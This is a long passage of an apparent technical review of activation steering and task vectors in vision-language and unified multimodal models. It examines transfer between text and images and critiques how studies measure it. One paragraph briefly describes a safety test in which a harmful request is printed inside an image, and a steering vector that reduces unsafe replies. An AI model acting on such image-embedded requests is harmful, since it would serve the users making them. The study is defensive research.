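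A rival explanation is that pictures specify the task less clearly. If a photograph is paired with the word "blue", the word might describe a shirt, the sky or a car. The model could recognise everything in the picture and still not know which rule the examples follow. A second set of tests on Idefics2, built from ordinary photographs and questions about them, fits this explanation. For "What color is the man's shirt?", Luo and colleagues removed the question and kept only the pictures and answers. The text version replaced each picture with a detailed description written by another model. Image-derived vectors scored 19% and text-derived ones 56%. Recognising a blue shirt is easy, so ambiguity seems the likelier cause, although a description may also help by naming the colour.

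Adding the object's name beside each picture in the examples could separate the two accounts, because it would remove the need for recognition but leave any ambiguity about the rule.

Wang and Li (2026) offer another explanation in *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*. They argue that the model works out the task from the example images, but the result reaches the end of the prompt too late. They built matched text and image versions of an odd-one-out task, in which four examples show whether to choose by shape or colour. With no examples, accuracy was similar for text and images. With four, Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 88.4% on text but 63.6% on images. In the middle layers, the labels in the image examples attended to the correct objects, even when the final answer was wrong. The last token of the prompt barely attended to those labels or objects until much later layers.

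That would matter a lot for task vectors, because Luo and colleagues copy the activation at the end of the prompt and, in the adapter-based models, get the best results from layers near the middle. The information might not have reached the end of the prompt by those layers. This would also help explain why Idefics2 does better with image examples in the prompt than with their vector. But attention patterns are indirect evidence, and when Wang and Li pushed the last token to attend to the positions the example labels had attended to, accuracy rose by at most about 1.1 points.

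Other work gives reason to doubt that current models learn much from image examples. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) describes the question as contested and cites several studies that credit the gains to the text or the prompt's format. In *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) tested relations such as "above" on synthetic scenes, where four image examples raised Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy only from 19.5% to 26.8%. Vectors they built from image examples still improved accuracy on queries without examples, so such vectors seem to be weak but of some use.

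### Vectors from the text-only parent

Luo and colleagues next computed the task vector in a text-only model and patched it into the vision-language model built from that model. For the same text examples, the vectors in Vicuna and LLaVA had an average cosine similarity of 0.95, and those in Mistral and Idefics2 averaged 0.89. Mismatched pairs averaged 0.58, which is a high baseline but clearly below the matched pairs.

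The borrowed vectors worked at least as well as the models' own on image queries. LLaVA scored 37% with Vicuna's vectors and 32% with its own, and Idefics2 scored 52% with Mistral's and 51% with its own. Results varied by task. In Idefics2, the borrowed vector raised the score on the currency task from 40% to 58% but lowered it on naming young animals from 62% to 55%. These results suggest that training on images did little damage to the vectors, but they don't show that the parent's vectors are better.

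*Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026) reports that vectors from the text-only parent model are also better for reasoning. It computes a vector by running a question and its answer through a model with and without the worked reasoning in between, then averaging the difference in activations at the answer tokens. It adds this vector to language tokens while Qwen2.5-VL-7B or InternVL2.5-8B generates an answer. The parent's vectors improved both models' scores on all three benchmarks with images, by 0.3 to 2.3 points. They beat vectors computed from text in the vision-language model itself in five of the six comparisons. The exception was Qwen2.5-VL on MathVista, a set of maths questions about images, where the model's own vector scored 70.7% and the parent's 69.1%. Both studies favour the parent's vectors, but the gains from the reasoning vectors are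 small.

Task vectors can also come from written instructions, without examples. Luo and colleagues copied the activation at the end of an instruction, such as "The capital city of the country:", and it worked about as well on image queries as a vector from five text examples. The average of the two vectors worked better than either one. The researchers also patched instruction vectors into prompts that already asked for something else. When the two requests were conflicting questions about the picture, the model addressed the patched question 36% of the time, compared with 9% when the same question was in the system prompt. GPT-4o judged which question each answer addressed, but not whether the answer was correct.

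### Different components for text and images

Although one task vector can serve both text and images, *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) found that models mostly use different parts to do the same task on each. The paper studied Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B on five tasks with matched text and image versions: counting, arithmetic, the order of coloured objects, facts about people and landmarks, and the mood of a scene. For counting, the text version might list "book tree book cup" and the image version might show the same objects, with both asking how many trees there are.

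A circuit is a small set of components that accounts for how a model does a task. Here a component is either an attention head, one of several attention operations that run in parallel in a layer, or a single neuron in the layer's other main part, the feed-forward network. Each counts separately at each position in the prompt. The researchers found circuits as follows:

1. They paired each prompt with another that has a different answer, and estimated how much the model's preference for the right answer would change if a component had its activation from the other prompt.
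2. They ranked the components by this effect and took them from the top, giving every component outside the set its activation from the other prompt. They stopped at the smallest set that preserved over 80% of the model's preference for the right answer.
3. They split each circuit into three parts: the data (the picture or the text that replaces it), the question, and the last token, where the model produces its answer.

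The overlap score for two circuits is the number of components in both divided by the number in either. Two sets of ten components with three in common score 3/17, or about 18%. The score is then corrected for the overlap between random circuits of the same sizes. The average corrected score was 18%. It was close to zero for the data, 12% for the question and 38% for the last token. The 12% for the question is surprising because the words of the question are nearly the same in both versions.

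Overlap shows only whether the components are the same, so the researchers also tested whether they do the same job. They replaced the part of the image circuit that handles the question with the matching part of the text circuit, then measured how well the mixed circuit did the task. They repeated this in the other direction and for the other parts. Swapping the parts for the question or the last token did little harm, but swapping the parts for the data lowered performance as much as using random components.

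These findings are compatible with those of Luo and colleagues. A task vector is the content of an activation, and a circuit is the set of components that write and read such contents, so different circuits can write nearly the same vector. Luo and colleagues patch the last token, where Nikankin and colleagues find the most overlap and interchangeable parts. Luo and colleagues also find that activations for the example inputs group by text or image, which fits the separate processing of the data, while task vectors group by task.

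The two studies would conflict only if sharing a task representation required sharing circuits. A text-derived vector works on image queries, which suggests that text and images represent a task in a similar way, while the 38% overlap at the last token suggests that mostly different components handle the two kinds of input. The studies also use different models, and Nikankin and colleagues state each task as a question, so they don't test how a model infers a task from image examples.

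The 18% overlap is also hard to interpret, because it is compared with random circuits but not with an upper benchmark, such as the overlap between two circuits found for the same text task from different prompts. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found that in text-only models, the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of each example's circuit. Two methods for finding the circuit of one task gave neuron circuits with an overlap of 0.16. Nikankin and colleagues average their scores over many prompts, which should make their circuits more stable, but the 18% overlap may still reflect the method as much as the difference between text and images.

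Measured overlap also depends on the size of the units being compared. When Li and Subramani counted whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, the circuits of different text tasks overlapped by 0.56 under one method. *MultAttnAttrib* (2026), which looks for the attention heads that locate evidence in long documents, finds that text and images share most of these heads, although some of the top-ranked ones serve only text or only images. The circuits that Nikankin and colleagues found can fairly be called disjoint, but that description does not apply to vision-language models in general.

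Their last experiment changes the image tokens, which the task-vector patch leaves alone. Comparing activations layer by layer, they found that image tokens became more like the matching text in later layers, often after the model had already passed the information on. So they copied the image tokens' activations from a later layer back into an earlier one and let the model continue from there. This raised accuracy on the image tasks by 4.6 points on average, closing about a third of the gap with text. The gain is probably somewhat overstated, because they report the best of many pairs of layers for each task. The same change usually helped less on the text versions.

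## Image-derived vectors used to steer what a model writes

Luo and colleagues got weaker task vectors from pictures than from text, but a task such as "name the capital" is awkward to show in pictures. An object or a mood should be easier. For example, a researcher can take pictures with and without a dog, subtract the activations for the second set from those for the first, add the result while the model describes another picture, and check whether the model writes about a dog.

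Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, ran this experiment on six models: Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B, Gemma-3-4B and 27B, and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B. For each concept, they did the following:

1. They showed the model 100 pairs of pictures, one with the concept and one without, along with a prompt such as "Describe the image concisely." They recorded the activation at the last token, at every layer.
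2. They averaged the differences to get one vector per layer.
3. They gave the model a new picture and a prompt, and added the vector at a single layer with strength 1. They repeated this for each layer.

The vectors were not rescaled, so steering at strength 1 moves the average activation without the concept exactly to the average activation with it. At strength 5, steering in the last layers failed, probably because the vector overwhelmed the other information the model needed to write a sentence.

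GPT-4o compared the steered and unsteered text and judged whether the steered text clearly expressed the concept. The success rates below are for each model's best layer.

| Concept | How the paired pictures differ | Average peak success rate | Range over the six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Photographs labelled with the emotion, against photographs labelled "contentment" | 0.754 | 0.556–0.900 |
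| Entity | The same picture before and after an edit removes the object | 0.587 | 0.395–0.647 |
| Visual style | The same picture redrawn in the style | 0.257 | 0.118–0.562 |
| Abstract concept | Photographs tagged with the concept, against photographs of its opposite, such as peace and war | 0.253 | 0.160–0.360 |

Deng and colleagues conclude that emotions are the easiest concepts to steer and abstract concepts the hardest, but their tests were not equally hard for all four kinds of concept. For emotions, the prompt was "Describe the emotional atmosphere of the image", so the answer would contain an emotion word anyway and the vector only had to change which one. For entities, the vector had to insert an object into the description of a picture that didn't contain it. When the researchers added the "fish" vector while the model described a still life of fruit, it wrote that a glass on the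 table contained what appeared to be a fish, though possibly only an artistic representation of one. The gap between style and abstract concepts means very little, because one model, Qwen3-VL-32B, accounts for much of the style average, which falls to about 0.20 without it.

The success rates are also hard to attribute to steering. GPT-4o was instructed to count a success if the unsteered text already mentioned the concept and the steered text kept it. Deng and colleagues do not report how often the unsteered text would have passed, and they did not test random vectors. They also report the best result from several dozen layers, which raises the rates further.

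### Where each kind of concept sits

Deng and colleagues measure how widely the steering effect spreads across layers with an index equal to 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. The index is near 0 if steering works at only one layer and near 1 if it works equally well at all of them. Calculated from success rates, it averages 0.07 for entities, 0.34 for styles and emotions, and 0.43 for abstract concepts. They take this to mean that a model stores knowledge of objects in a few specific layers and spreads abstract concepts across the network.

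Deng and colleagues also recorded the layer at which each sample responded most strongly. In Gemma 3, emotions peaked in the middle layers, abstract concepts peaked late, and styles were spread widely. Entities had two peaks, which they attribute to the model recognising the object in the middle layers and continuing to refine it until the end. The 4B and 27B versions of Gemma 3 had similar patterns, but the other model families differed, so where a concept peaks in one family is a poor guide to where it peaks in another.

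The contrast between entities and abstract concepts depends on the measure. Deng and colleagues also report a "logit boost", which is e raised to the change in a word's logit, the raw score the model gives the word before converting scores to probabilities. On this measure, the index is 0.93 for entities and 0.94 for abstract concepts, so both are spread almost evenly. Steering succeeds only if it is strong enough to change the written text, and this cut-off can make a gradual effect look narrow. The index on success rates therefore shows where steering changes the text, which may not be where the model stores the concept.

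Deng and colleagues suggest that larger models are more capable partly because they can spread abstract concepts over more layers. The index for abstract concepts rises with model size in both Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL. But these are only two pairs of models, and the larger Qwen3-VL model had a slightly lower success rate on abstract concepts.

### Subtracting a concept

Adding a vector can show that a direction is enough to bring a concept into the text. To test whether the model needs the direction to mention an object, Deng and colleagues subtracted it while the model described pictures. The model mentioned the object much less often, especially when they subtracted the vector in deeper layers, but the logit boost for the object's word rose, reaching 10⁶ to 10⁸.

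Deng and colleagues explain this as compensation. They argue that the picture keeps supplying evidence of the object through "cross-attention", and that the model attends more and more to the picture to recover what the subtraction removed. But these models keep image and word tokens in one sequence and have no separate cross-attention layers for pictures, so the mechanism can't be quite as they describe it. Compensation could still happen through ordinary self-attention if the image tokens still hold information about the object and later layers copy it to the last token again. Deng and colleagues measured no attention weights here and acknowledge that they inferred the mechanism from the model's behaviour.

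Another possible explanation is that subtracting a large vector raises many scores at once. A word's probability depends on how its score compares with all the others, so the word can become less likely even as its logit boost grows, without the model compensating for anything. Suppose that subtracting a vector raises the score of "cat" from 10 to 25 and the score of "dog" from 12 to 40. The logit boost for "cat" is e¹⁵, or about 3 million, which is within the reported range. Yet "cat" has gone from about one-seventh as likely as "dog" to about one three-millionth as likely. Reporting the word's probability or its rank among all words, with a random vector as a control, would separate the two explanations.

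### What the steered queries contain

Every steered query that Deng and colleagues describe includes an image. Most of these images are ordinary pictures, but one experiment also used plain white images and random noise. Ordinary pictures gave the highest success rates. White images gave the largest logit boost, but the model seldom mentioned the concept when shown them, and did so more often when shown noise. Deng and colleagues suggest that the model checks for visual support before it mentions an object, and that it can misread noise as that support.

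The researchers derive the vectors from pictures and test them on pictures, so the success rates are a same-modality baseline, even though the output is text. To test transfer from images to text, they could add the "dog" vector while the model answers a prompt with no picture, such as a request for a short story, and count the stories with a dog in them. The test with a white image comes closest, but the model still receives image tokens and a prompt about a picture. Zeng and colleagues steer text with image-derived vectors, but in unified models.

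Image-derived vectors can also transfer from one kind of image to another. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes colour vectors made from synthetic images of a single coloured shape. Adding them changed the colour that models reported for objects in 60 real photographs, despite varied lighting and shades. This is useful to anyone who wants to make vectors from synthetic images, which are easy to produce, but it isn't a transfer from images to text.

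### What the last token holds

The last token of the prompt is a text token, so any information it holds about the image reached it through attention. The model also predicts the first word of its answer from this position. A "dog" vector extracted there from images may therefore mostly capture whether the model is about to write about a dog, and sentences about dogs might give nearly the same vector.

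The main caveat to the results of Deng and colleagues is that they come from steering with a last-token vector. This shows that the model has extracted the concept from the picture and that the extracted form can influence the text. It doesn't show that a direction found in the image tokens would work on words, or the reverse. Nikankin and colleagues found low overlap at the data tokens, which is a reason not to assume either. The same caveat applies to any truthfulness probe that reads the last token.

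A check that Deng and colleagues call faithfulness doesn't remove the problem. They divide the change in the concept word's score that the vector causes by the change that a real picture of the concept causes. The ratios run from 0.78 to 0.98, which they take as evidence that the vectors represent the concepts genuinely. But consider the last layer, and ignore the normalisation step before the output. The score is w·h for some fixed list of weights w, so the average change from the real pictures is

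mean(w·h₊ − w·h₋) = w·mean(h₊ − h₋) = w·v

and w·v is also exactly what adding the vector contributes. The ratio is 1 by construction, whatever the pictures show. In earlier layers it could fall well below 1, and would mean more, but Deng and colleagues don't say which layer their ratios come from.

Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues read their vectors even later. In *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*, they average the activations for one set of answers and subtract the average for another set. The inputs are pictures with questions, but the vector points from the second set of answers towards the first.

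A cleaner design computes the vector from image tokens and adds it to image tokens. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for six emotions in Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and Ministral-3-8B. At a layer about two-thirds of the way through each model, the researchers averaged the activations over all the image tokens of each picture. To get each emotion's vector, they subtracted the average of all six emotions from that emotion's average. They scaled the vector to half the typical length of an activation at that layer and added it to every image token of new photographs of faces.

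In Qwen3-VL, steering this way raised the log-probability of the matching emotion by 4.96, which multiplies its probability by about 140, and lowered the log-probabilities of the other five emotions by an average of 1.43. Log-probabilities already take the other words into account, so the objection to the logit boost doesn't apply. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. In one test, steering changed the predicted emotion on 47% of images but the predicted gender on only 2%.

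Xing and colleagues then replaced the image-derived vectors with ones computed from short stories in the same model, and changed nothing else. The effects were similar in all three models, although the text-derived and image-derived vectors for the same emotion had cosine similarities of only 0.15 to 0.31. This is much better evidence of transfer than any last-token result, because the source is purely text and the steered positions are image tokens. The experiment also partly answers the objection that the vector in Gan and colleagues' colour test may have only passed on the name of a colour. Steering towards anger or fear made the models more likely to call a face dangerous, and steering towards happiness made them more likely to call it safe. Neither answer names an emotion, though both words are closely associated with emotions.

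### Two methods for reducing hallucination

Vision-language models often describe objects that aren't in the picture, which researchers call hallucination. Two steering methods that aim to reduce it use images together with text. They aren't transfer experiments, though they are easy to mistake for them.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering*, compute a visual vector and a textual vector from the same 50 examples. For the visual vector, they hide random patches in 50 copies of each picture, average the image encoder's activations over the copies, and subtract the activations for the intact picture. They chose this method because they had found that averaging features over many slightly damaged copies reduces hallucination. For the textual vector, they pair each picture with an accurate caption and then with a version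 to which a GPT model has added false details, and take the difference between the two sets of activations at the last token. In both cases, they keep only the main direction shared by the 50 differences. They add the visual vector throughout the image encoder and the textual vector throughout the language model.

These are their results for LLaVA-1.5 on 500 pictures, scored with a standard measure that compares the objects in a caption with those in the picture.

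| Steering | Captions mentioning an absent object (%) | Absent objects among all objects mentioned (%) | Average caption length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0 | 15.2 | 102.2 |
| Visual vector only | 43.2 | 12.7 | 93.4 |
| Textual vector only | 41.0 | 12.9 | 92.2 |
| Both | 35.8 | 11.1 | 93.8 |

The two gains are nearly additive, which suggests that the vectors do different things. The steered captions are 8–10% shorter, which leaves less room for errors. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) also reports that the method affects the competition between ending the text and continuing it. Length probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the steered captions mentioned slightly more of the objects actually in the images.

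The visual vector provides no evidence about transfer between images and text. It acts inside the image encoder, before the connector, where there are no word tokens, and it represents the effect of hiding patches, not a concept. The textual vector comes closer to showing transfer, because it is computed from an accurate and a false caption of the same picture, and it improves captions for other pictures. But the model processed both captions with the picture, so the vector may encode whether a caption matches its picture, which a vector computed from the captions alone could not.

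Parekh and colleagues also contrast two texts that follow the same picture, and add a separate vector for each query. On yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, they first computed a vector from the right and wrong answers to each question and added it to the tokens that LLaVA-1.5 generated. Average accuracy over three sets of questions rose from 80.5% to 87.2%. This is an upper limit, since computing the vector requires knowing the answer. In the practical version, a small network predicted the vector from the activation at the question's last token, and accuracy was 83.6%.

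One fixed vector, the average over the training questions, lowered accuracy to 79.4%, while a random vector lowered it to 78.3%. Parekh and colleagues think the average failed because the questions cover a variety of objects. A simpler cause may be that half of the questions have the answer "yes" and half "no", so their vectors point in opposite directions and largely cancel. If so, the small network mostly has to predict whether the answer is yes or no, and it acts more like a trained probe whose prediction is fed back to the model than like a steering vector for truthfulness. Either way, the method has no single hallucination direction to try transferring between text and images.

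A fixed vector did much better on safety, where the desired behaviour is similar for most queries. In this test, the harmful request was printed in the picture and the accompanying text was harmless. Parekh and colleagues used a second model to score how unsafe the replies were. The average score was 0.276 without steering, 0.089 with one fixed vector contrasting safe and harmful replies, and 0.082 with the small network. A random vector of the same length lowered the score to 0.183 but also reduced the quality of the replies.

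## Steering models that generate both text and images

The models in the experiments so far take in images but produce only text. A unified multimodal model produces both, so a researcher can add the same "happy" vector while the model generates text tokens or image tokens, and check whether the prose or the faces become happier. The researcher can also compare each transferred vector with a same-modality baseline in the same model, a baseline that Gan and colleagues did not have.

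Two studies from 2026 did this. Both report that text-derived vectors steer images, but they disagree about whether image-derived vectors steer text.

### Transfer in one direction

Yu Wang and Sharon Li posted *Do Unified Multimodal Models Think in One Space?* in July 2026. In an October paper, Zeng and colleagues describe its main result as a strong asymmetry in which text-derived vectors transferred well to image generation but image-derived vectors steered text poorly.

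Wang and Li worked mainly with BAGEL, which has separate weights and training objectives for generating language and images. It writes text one token at a time but generates images by diffusion, refining noise in steps. According to *UniSpace* (2026), BAGEL uses tokens from a vision encoder to understand images and a compressed code, suited to reconstructing images, to generate them. The two pathways exchange information through shared self-attention.

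According to Zeng and colleagues, Wang and Li built both their text and image vectors from pairs of text inputs that differ only minimally. Presumably they got the image vectors by reading activations while the model generated a picture from each prompt. They measured the effect on text using questions with fixed answers, not free writing.

### Three models with shared weights

Zeng and colleagues steered UniAR (8 billion parameters), Emu3.5 (34 billion) and Liquid (7 billion). For each of eight concepts, they computed one vector from their matched sentences and another from 100 pairs of edited pictures. For the pictures, they averaged the activations over all of each picture's image tokens.

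They steered a block of four neighbouring layers, or eight in Emu3.5, which is about twice as deep as the other models. They tried blocks about a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each model. Each layer received the vector computed at that layer.

Each concept had 20 test prompts that avoided both of its extremes. For images, a prompt described a scene, such as a portrait of a person with a neutral expression. For text, the prompt told the model to describe its day in the city and include the subject of the scene, such as a traffic cone. The researchers chose this instruction after trying others, because plain requests for a description often made the models focus on one aspect, refuse, or reply in a data format, which made the effects of steering hard to see.

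Gemini 3.7 Flash then compared each steered output with the unsteered one for the same prompt. For emotion, the judge was randomly asked either which output showed more happiness or which showed more sadness. A steered output scored 1 if the judge picked the correct output, and 0 if it picked the other or called a tie. Randomizing the question was a good precaution, because a judge that always picked the output that looked damaged would be right only half the time.

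Three people also answered the same kind of question about each of 320 other pairs. The judge agreed with their majority at a Cohen's κ of 0.62, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If the three possible answers were equally common, this would mean that the judge matched the majority on about 75% of pairs. That agreement is high enough to detect large effects, but too low to give much weight to differences such as 0.85 versus 0.95 in the results below.

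The judge was also told to ignore quality, so a reply that just repeated "happy" could count as a success. This matters mostly for text. At the strengths where steering text worked best, a separate fluency score had fallen to about three quarters of its unsteered level, and it collapsed at higher strengths. Images kept about 90% of their coherence at strengths where steering had nearly its full effect.

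### Recovery for each concept

The share of the 20 prompts that score 1 is the concept rate. Zeng and colleagues measured it at five strengths in each direction, plotted it against strength, and took the area under the curve (AUC), scaled so that it equals 1 if the judge found the concept in every output at every strength. Recovery compares the areas for two vectors on the same kind of output:

recovery on images = AUC(text-derived vector on images) / AUC(image-derived vector on images)

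recovery on text = AUC(image-derived vector on text) / AUC(text-derived vector on text)

These are the averages over the three models and three layer ranges.

| Concept | Opposites | Text-derived vector on images | Image-derived vector on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | sad / happy | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Age | young / old | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Cleanness | clean / dirty | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Chaos | peaceful / chaotic | 1.06 | 0.70 |
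| Size | small / large | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| Depth | far / near | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Position | left / right | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Colour | blue / red | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Mean | | 1.04 | 0.68 |

The table supports transfer in both directions, with text-derived vectors transferring better. The means in its bottom row are somewhat generous, though, because the researchers left out any result whose same-modality baseline had an AUC below 0.2. They did this because dividing by such a small number means little. The exclusion removed left/right, the one clear failure, from seven of the nine combinations of model and layer range in each direction, so that concept hardly affects the means. Averaging the eight rows equally gives 0.94 and 0.62.

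Recovery for emotion also varies more across models and layers than the two scores of 0.95 suggest. Image-derived emotion vectors recovered only 0.48 of the baseline on text in the early layers of Liquid, but 1.59 in the late layers of Emu3.5. In the middle layers of UniAR, recovery was close to even, at 1.05 on images and 0.99 on text.

Transfer is most lopsided for size. Image-derived size vectors recovered at most 0.50 of the baseline on text in any model at any layer depth. The image pairs may be part of the reason. The editing model had to turn a subject into a giant reaching near the top of the frame to make it "large", and enlarge it until it filled most of the frame to make it "near". These edits change a picture in much the same way, so a vector computed from the size pairs may partly represent "close up". A person can tell a giant traffic cone from a nearby one by the surroundings,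 but an average over all the image tokens might not preserve that distinction well. If this is right, text steered with the size vector should contain more close-up detail, which the judge could have scored with the question it used for the depth concept.

Steering toward left or right failed nearly everywhere, and the only moderate success came from adding image-derived vectors to images in UniAR. Averaging over image tokens again seems a poor fit, because a subject's position depends on which tokens show it. It is also not obvious how adding the same vector to every token could move the subject from some tokens to others. In text, an account of a day in the city rarely needs to mention left or right.

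The eight-concept experiment has no random-vector control like the one Parekh and colleagues ran, but the failed left/right vectors partly fill that gap. The researchers computed them by the same method as the other vectors, gave them the same length and added them at the same strengths, yet these vectors produced almost no recovery. A large disturbance of the activations is therefore not enough by itself to score well with this judge.

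### How recovery can exceed 1

A recovery above 1 means that a vector from text steers images better than a vector from images does. Zeng and colleagues think this reflects weak image-derived vectors more than unusually strong transfer. In the middle layers, image-derived vectors steering images reached an average AUC of 0.83 in UniAR but only 0.44 in Emu3.5 and 0.43 in Liquid. Text-derived vectors had recoveries there of 0.84, 1.23 and 1.29. Multiplying each recovery by its baseline gives a rough idea of the actual effect:

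- UniAR: 0.84 × 0.83 ≈ 0.70
- Emu3.5: 1.23 × 0.44 ≈ 0.54
- Liquid: 1.29 × 0.43 ≈ 0.55

So text-derived vectors probably steered images best in UniAR, the model with the lowest recovery. A measure that uses learned visual similarity instead of the judge gives similar results. It compares each steered image with two edited versions of the unsteered image, one for each extreme of the concept. Steering moved UniAR's images a long way towards the intended version for most concepts, but moved those of Emu3.5 and Liquid by only a few points out of 100.

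Image-derived vectors are weak in Emu3.5 and Liquid. The researchers suspect that UniAR differs because its image tokens align with language. Noise also contributes for some concepts. When the researchers computed each vector twice, from random halves of its pairs, the two versions usually had a cosine similarity of at least 0.91. The exceptions were the image-derived emotion and left/right vectors of Emu3.5 and Liquid, at 0.45 to 0.84. A facial expression occupies a small part of many pictures, so an average over every image token may contain little information about it.

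The choice of steering strengths also affects recovery. Every vector has length one, so the strength α alone sets the size of the shift. The range of α differed greatly between models and settings.

| Model | Either vector on text | Image-derived vector on images | Text-derived vector on images |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAR | ±100 | ±10 | ±15 |
| Emu3.5 | ±25 | ±1.5 | ±5 |
| Liquid | ±25 | ±0.5 | ±1.5 |

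Each range ends just past the point where outputs become incoherent text or ruined images. As a result, the text-derived vector is applied about three times as strongly as its baseline in Emu3.5 and Liquid, the two models where recovery on images exceeds 1, but only 1.5 times as strongly in UniAR.

The range of α over which a vector is measured can change its recovery score. Suppose a vector's concept rate rises linearly from 0 to 0.9 as α goes from 0 to 3, then stays at 0.9. Its average concept rate is 0.63 when measured up to α = 5 and 0.77 when measured up to α = 10. Dividing the second average by the first gives a "recovery" of 1.2 for a vector compared with itself.

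The real ranges are not arbitrary in this way, because a wide range means that the pictures stayed intact under stronger steering, which is useful to anyone who wants to steer them. But a recovery of 1.2 could then come from the vector doing less damage rather than representing the concept better. At equal α the comparison might well go the other way, since transferred vectors generally need more strength.

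The researchers picked the ranges using the middle layers and a few prompts, then applied them at every depth, which makes comparisons between layers somewhat less certain. Single points on the curves are also uncertain because each is based on 20 comparisons. If the true concept rate is 0.5, the standard error of one point is about 0.11.

### Image-derived vectors on text

The disagreement with Wang and Li is about applying image-derived vectors to text, where recovery averages 0.68 but varies widely between models. These are the mean recoveries by layer range.

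| Model | Vector and output | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAR | Text-derived on images | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| UniAR | Image-derived on text | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Emu3.5 | Text-derived on images | 1.15 | 1.23 | 0.95 |
| Emu3.5 | Image-derived on text | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Liquid | Text-derived on images | 1.07 | 1.29 | 1.24 |
| Liquid | Image-derived on text | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.91 |

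In UniAR, transfer is about equal in the two directions, averaging 0.82 on images and 0.84 on text. Left/right lowers the image average in two layer ranges but never the text average. Without it, the image average rises to about 0.89. Nearly all the asymmetry in the overall means comes from Emu3.5 and Liquid, where the image-derived vectors are weak on images too. Vectors that can hardly steer images should not be expected to steer text well, so these two models' results reflect the quality of the vectors more than how well they transfer.

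The recoveries of 0.87 and 0.91 in the late layers of these two models are harder to interpret. They could mean that text and images share directions only in those layers, but the text-derived baseline may also be weak there. Some individual recoveries in those layers are well above 1, including 1.81 for colour in Emu3.5 and 1.35 for emotion in Liquid, and it seems unlikely that an image-derived colour vector really affects writing almost twice as much as one computed from the words "red" and "blue".

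Zeng and colleagues also steered text with weighted averages of the text-derived and image-derived vectors, but found no clear improvement over the text-derived vector alone. The best of three averages had an AUC of 0.58, compared with 0.56 for the text-derived vector and 0.47 for the image-derived one, and its gain over the text-derived vector was too small to distinguish from noise in the judge. Averaging the text-derived vector with a random direction gave 0.50. If the two vectors were estimates of the same direction with separate errors, their average should have done better than either. The image-derived vector clearly steers text, but apparently it adds almost nothing that the text-derived vector lacks.

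### Concepts that belong to one modality

Zeng and colleagues also tested concepts that, unlike happiness and redness, exist mainly in either text or images, to see what the vector would do in the other. They ran these tests only on UniAR and reported mostly examples chosen to illustrate an effect, with few scores.

One vector came from sentences that differed only in register, such as "I need to go" and "I gotta go". When the researchers added it to text in the formal direction, contractions in messages to a friend fell from 49 to 0 over twenty prompts. They then added it to image tokens, with prompts that mentioned neither clothes nor formality. In the formal direction, people wore suits, shoes became dress shoes, laundry was neatly stacked and the menu had plain type. In the colloquial direction, scenes became warmer and more cluttered.

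A vector from English sentences to their French translations did something similar. It gave houses mansard roofs, made a town square grander, and filled posters and newspapers with French-looking words that don't exist. Scenes that the prompt placed in East Asia stayed East Asian at every steering strength, so the vector affected only what the prompt left open. A vector made the same way from Chinese translations mostly added lettering.

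Both results could arise because formal writing and suits appear together in the text and captions that a model learns from, as do the French language and French buildings. The model need not have one abstract concept of formality that covers grammar and clothing. A vector for formal language may include much of the setting in which people use it, so steering with it can have unexpected effects. Zeng and colleagues found that the French vector also made people look more feminine, which would have been hard to predict from the sentence pairs.

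To steer text with a vector from images, the researchers paired pictures with copies reduced to 48 × 48 pixels, and added the resulting vector while the model wrote. Steering towards low resolution made its accounts of a day in the city short and vague. In one, it described looking out of a window at a "blurry" view and wrote that it was not sure what it was doing. That reply had 36 words, against 65 without steering. Other vectors of the same size, including random ones, gave replies of 57 to 73 words, so the shortening is specific to this vector. The change is consistent with a model describing something it can't see clearly.

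A motion-blur vector, also computed from pictures, added words about speed and movement to the text. When the model completed "the runner looks", the vector raised the model's preference for "blurry" over its opposite from 6% to 99%.

Camera height did not transfer as well. The vector changed whether generated pictures showed their subject from above or below, but it left free writing almost unchanged. Zeng and colleagues then gave the model the unfinished sentence "The shot was taken from". Without steering, "below" had a probability of 3.7% and "above" 21.1%. Steering towards a low camera reversed the order, to 12.8% for "below" and 4.7% for "above", but some other word, such as "the", was still more likely than either. When asked directly whether the shot was taken from above or below, the model answered "above" at every steering strength. Swapping the two words in the question changed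 its answer more than steering did.

Those three tests used the same vector in the same model. A researcher who ran only the sentence completion and compared the two words would report strong transfer to text, while one who ran only the direct question would report none.

### Where the studies differ

Wang and Li used questions with fixed answers, so the camera-height result is directly relevant to the disagreement. A vector can raise the probability of an answer without making it the most likely one, and a score based on the final answer misses that increase. Zeng and colleagues' method is more sensitive because each reply is a few sentences long, the steered concept can appear anywhere in it, and the judge only has to notice that one text shows more of the concept than another. They also chose a prompt that left plenty of room for steering to change the reply, whereas their formality vector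 had little effect when the model described a bowl of fruit.

The difference in output could explain why image-derived vectors seemed to fail in one study and succeed in the other. It would explain the asymmetry Wang and Li found only if judging pictures was also a more sensitive test than asking questions, which seems likely. A slightly happier face looks happier, but a model that is slightly more inclined to answer "happy" may still answer "neutral".

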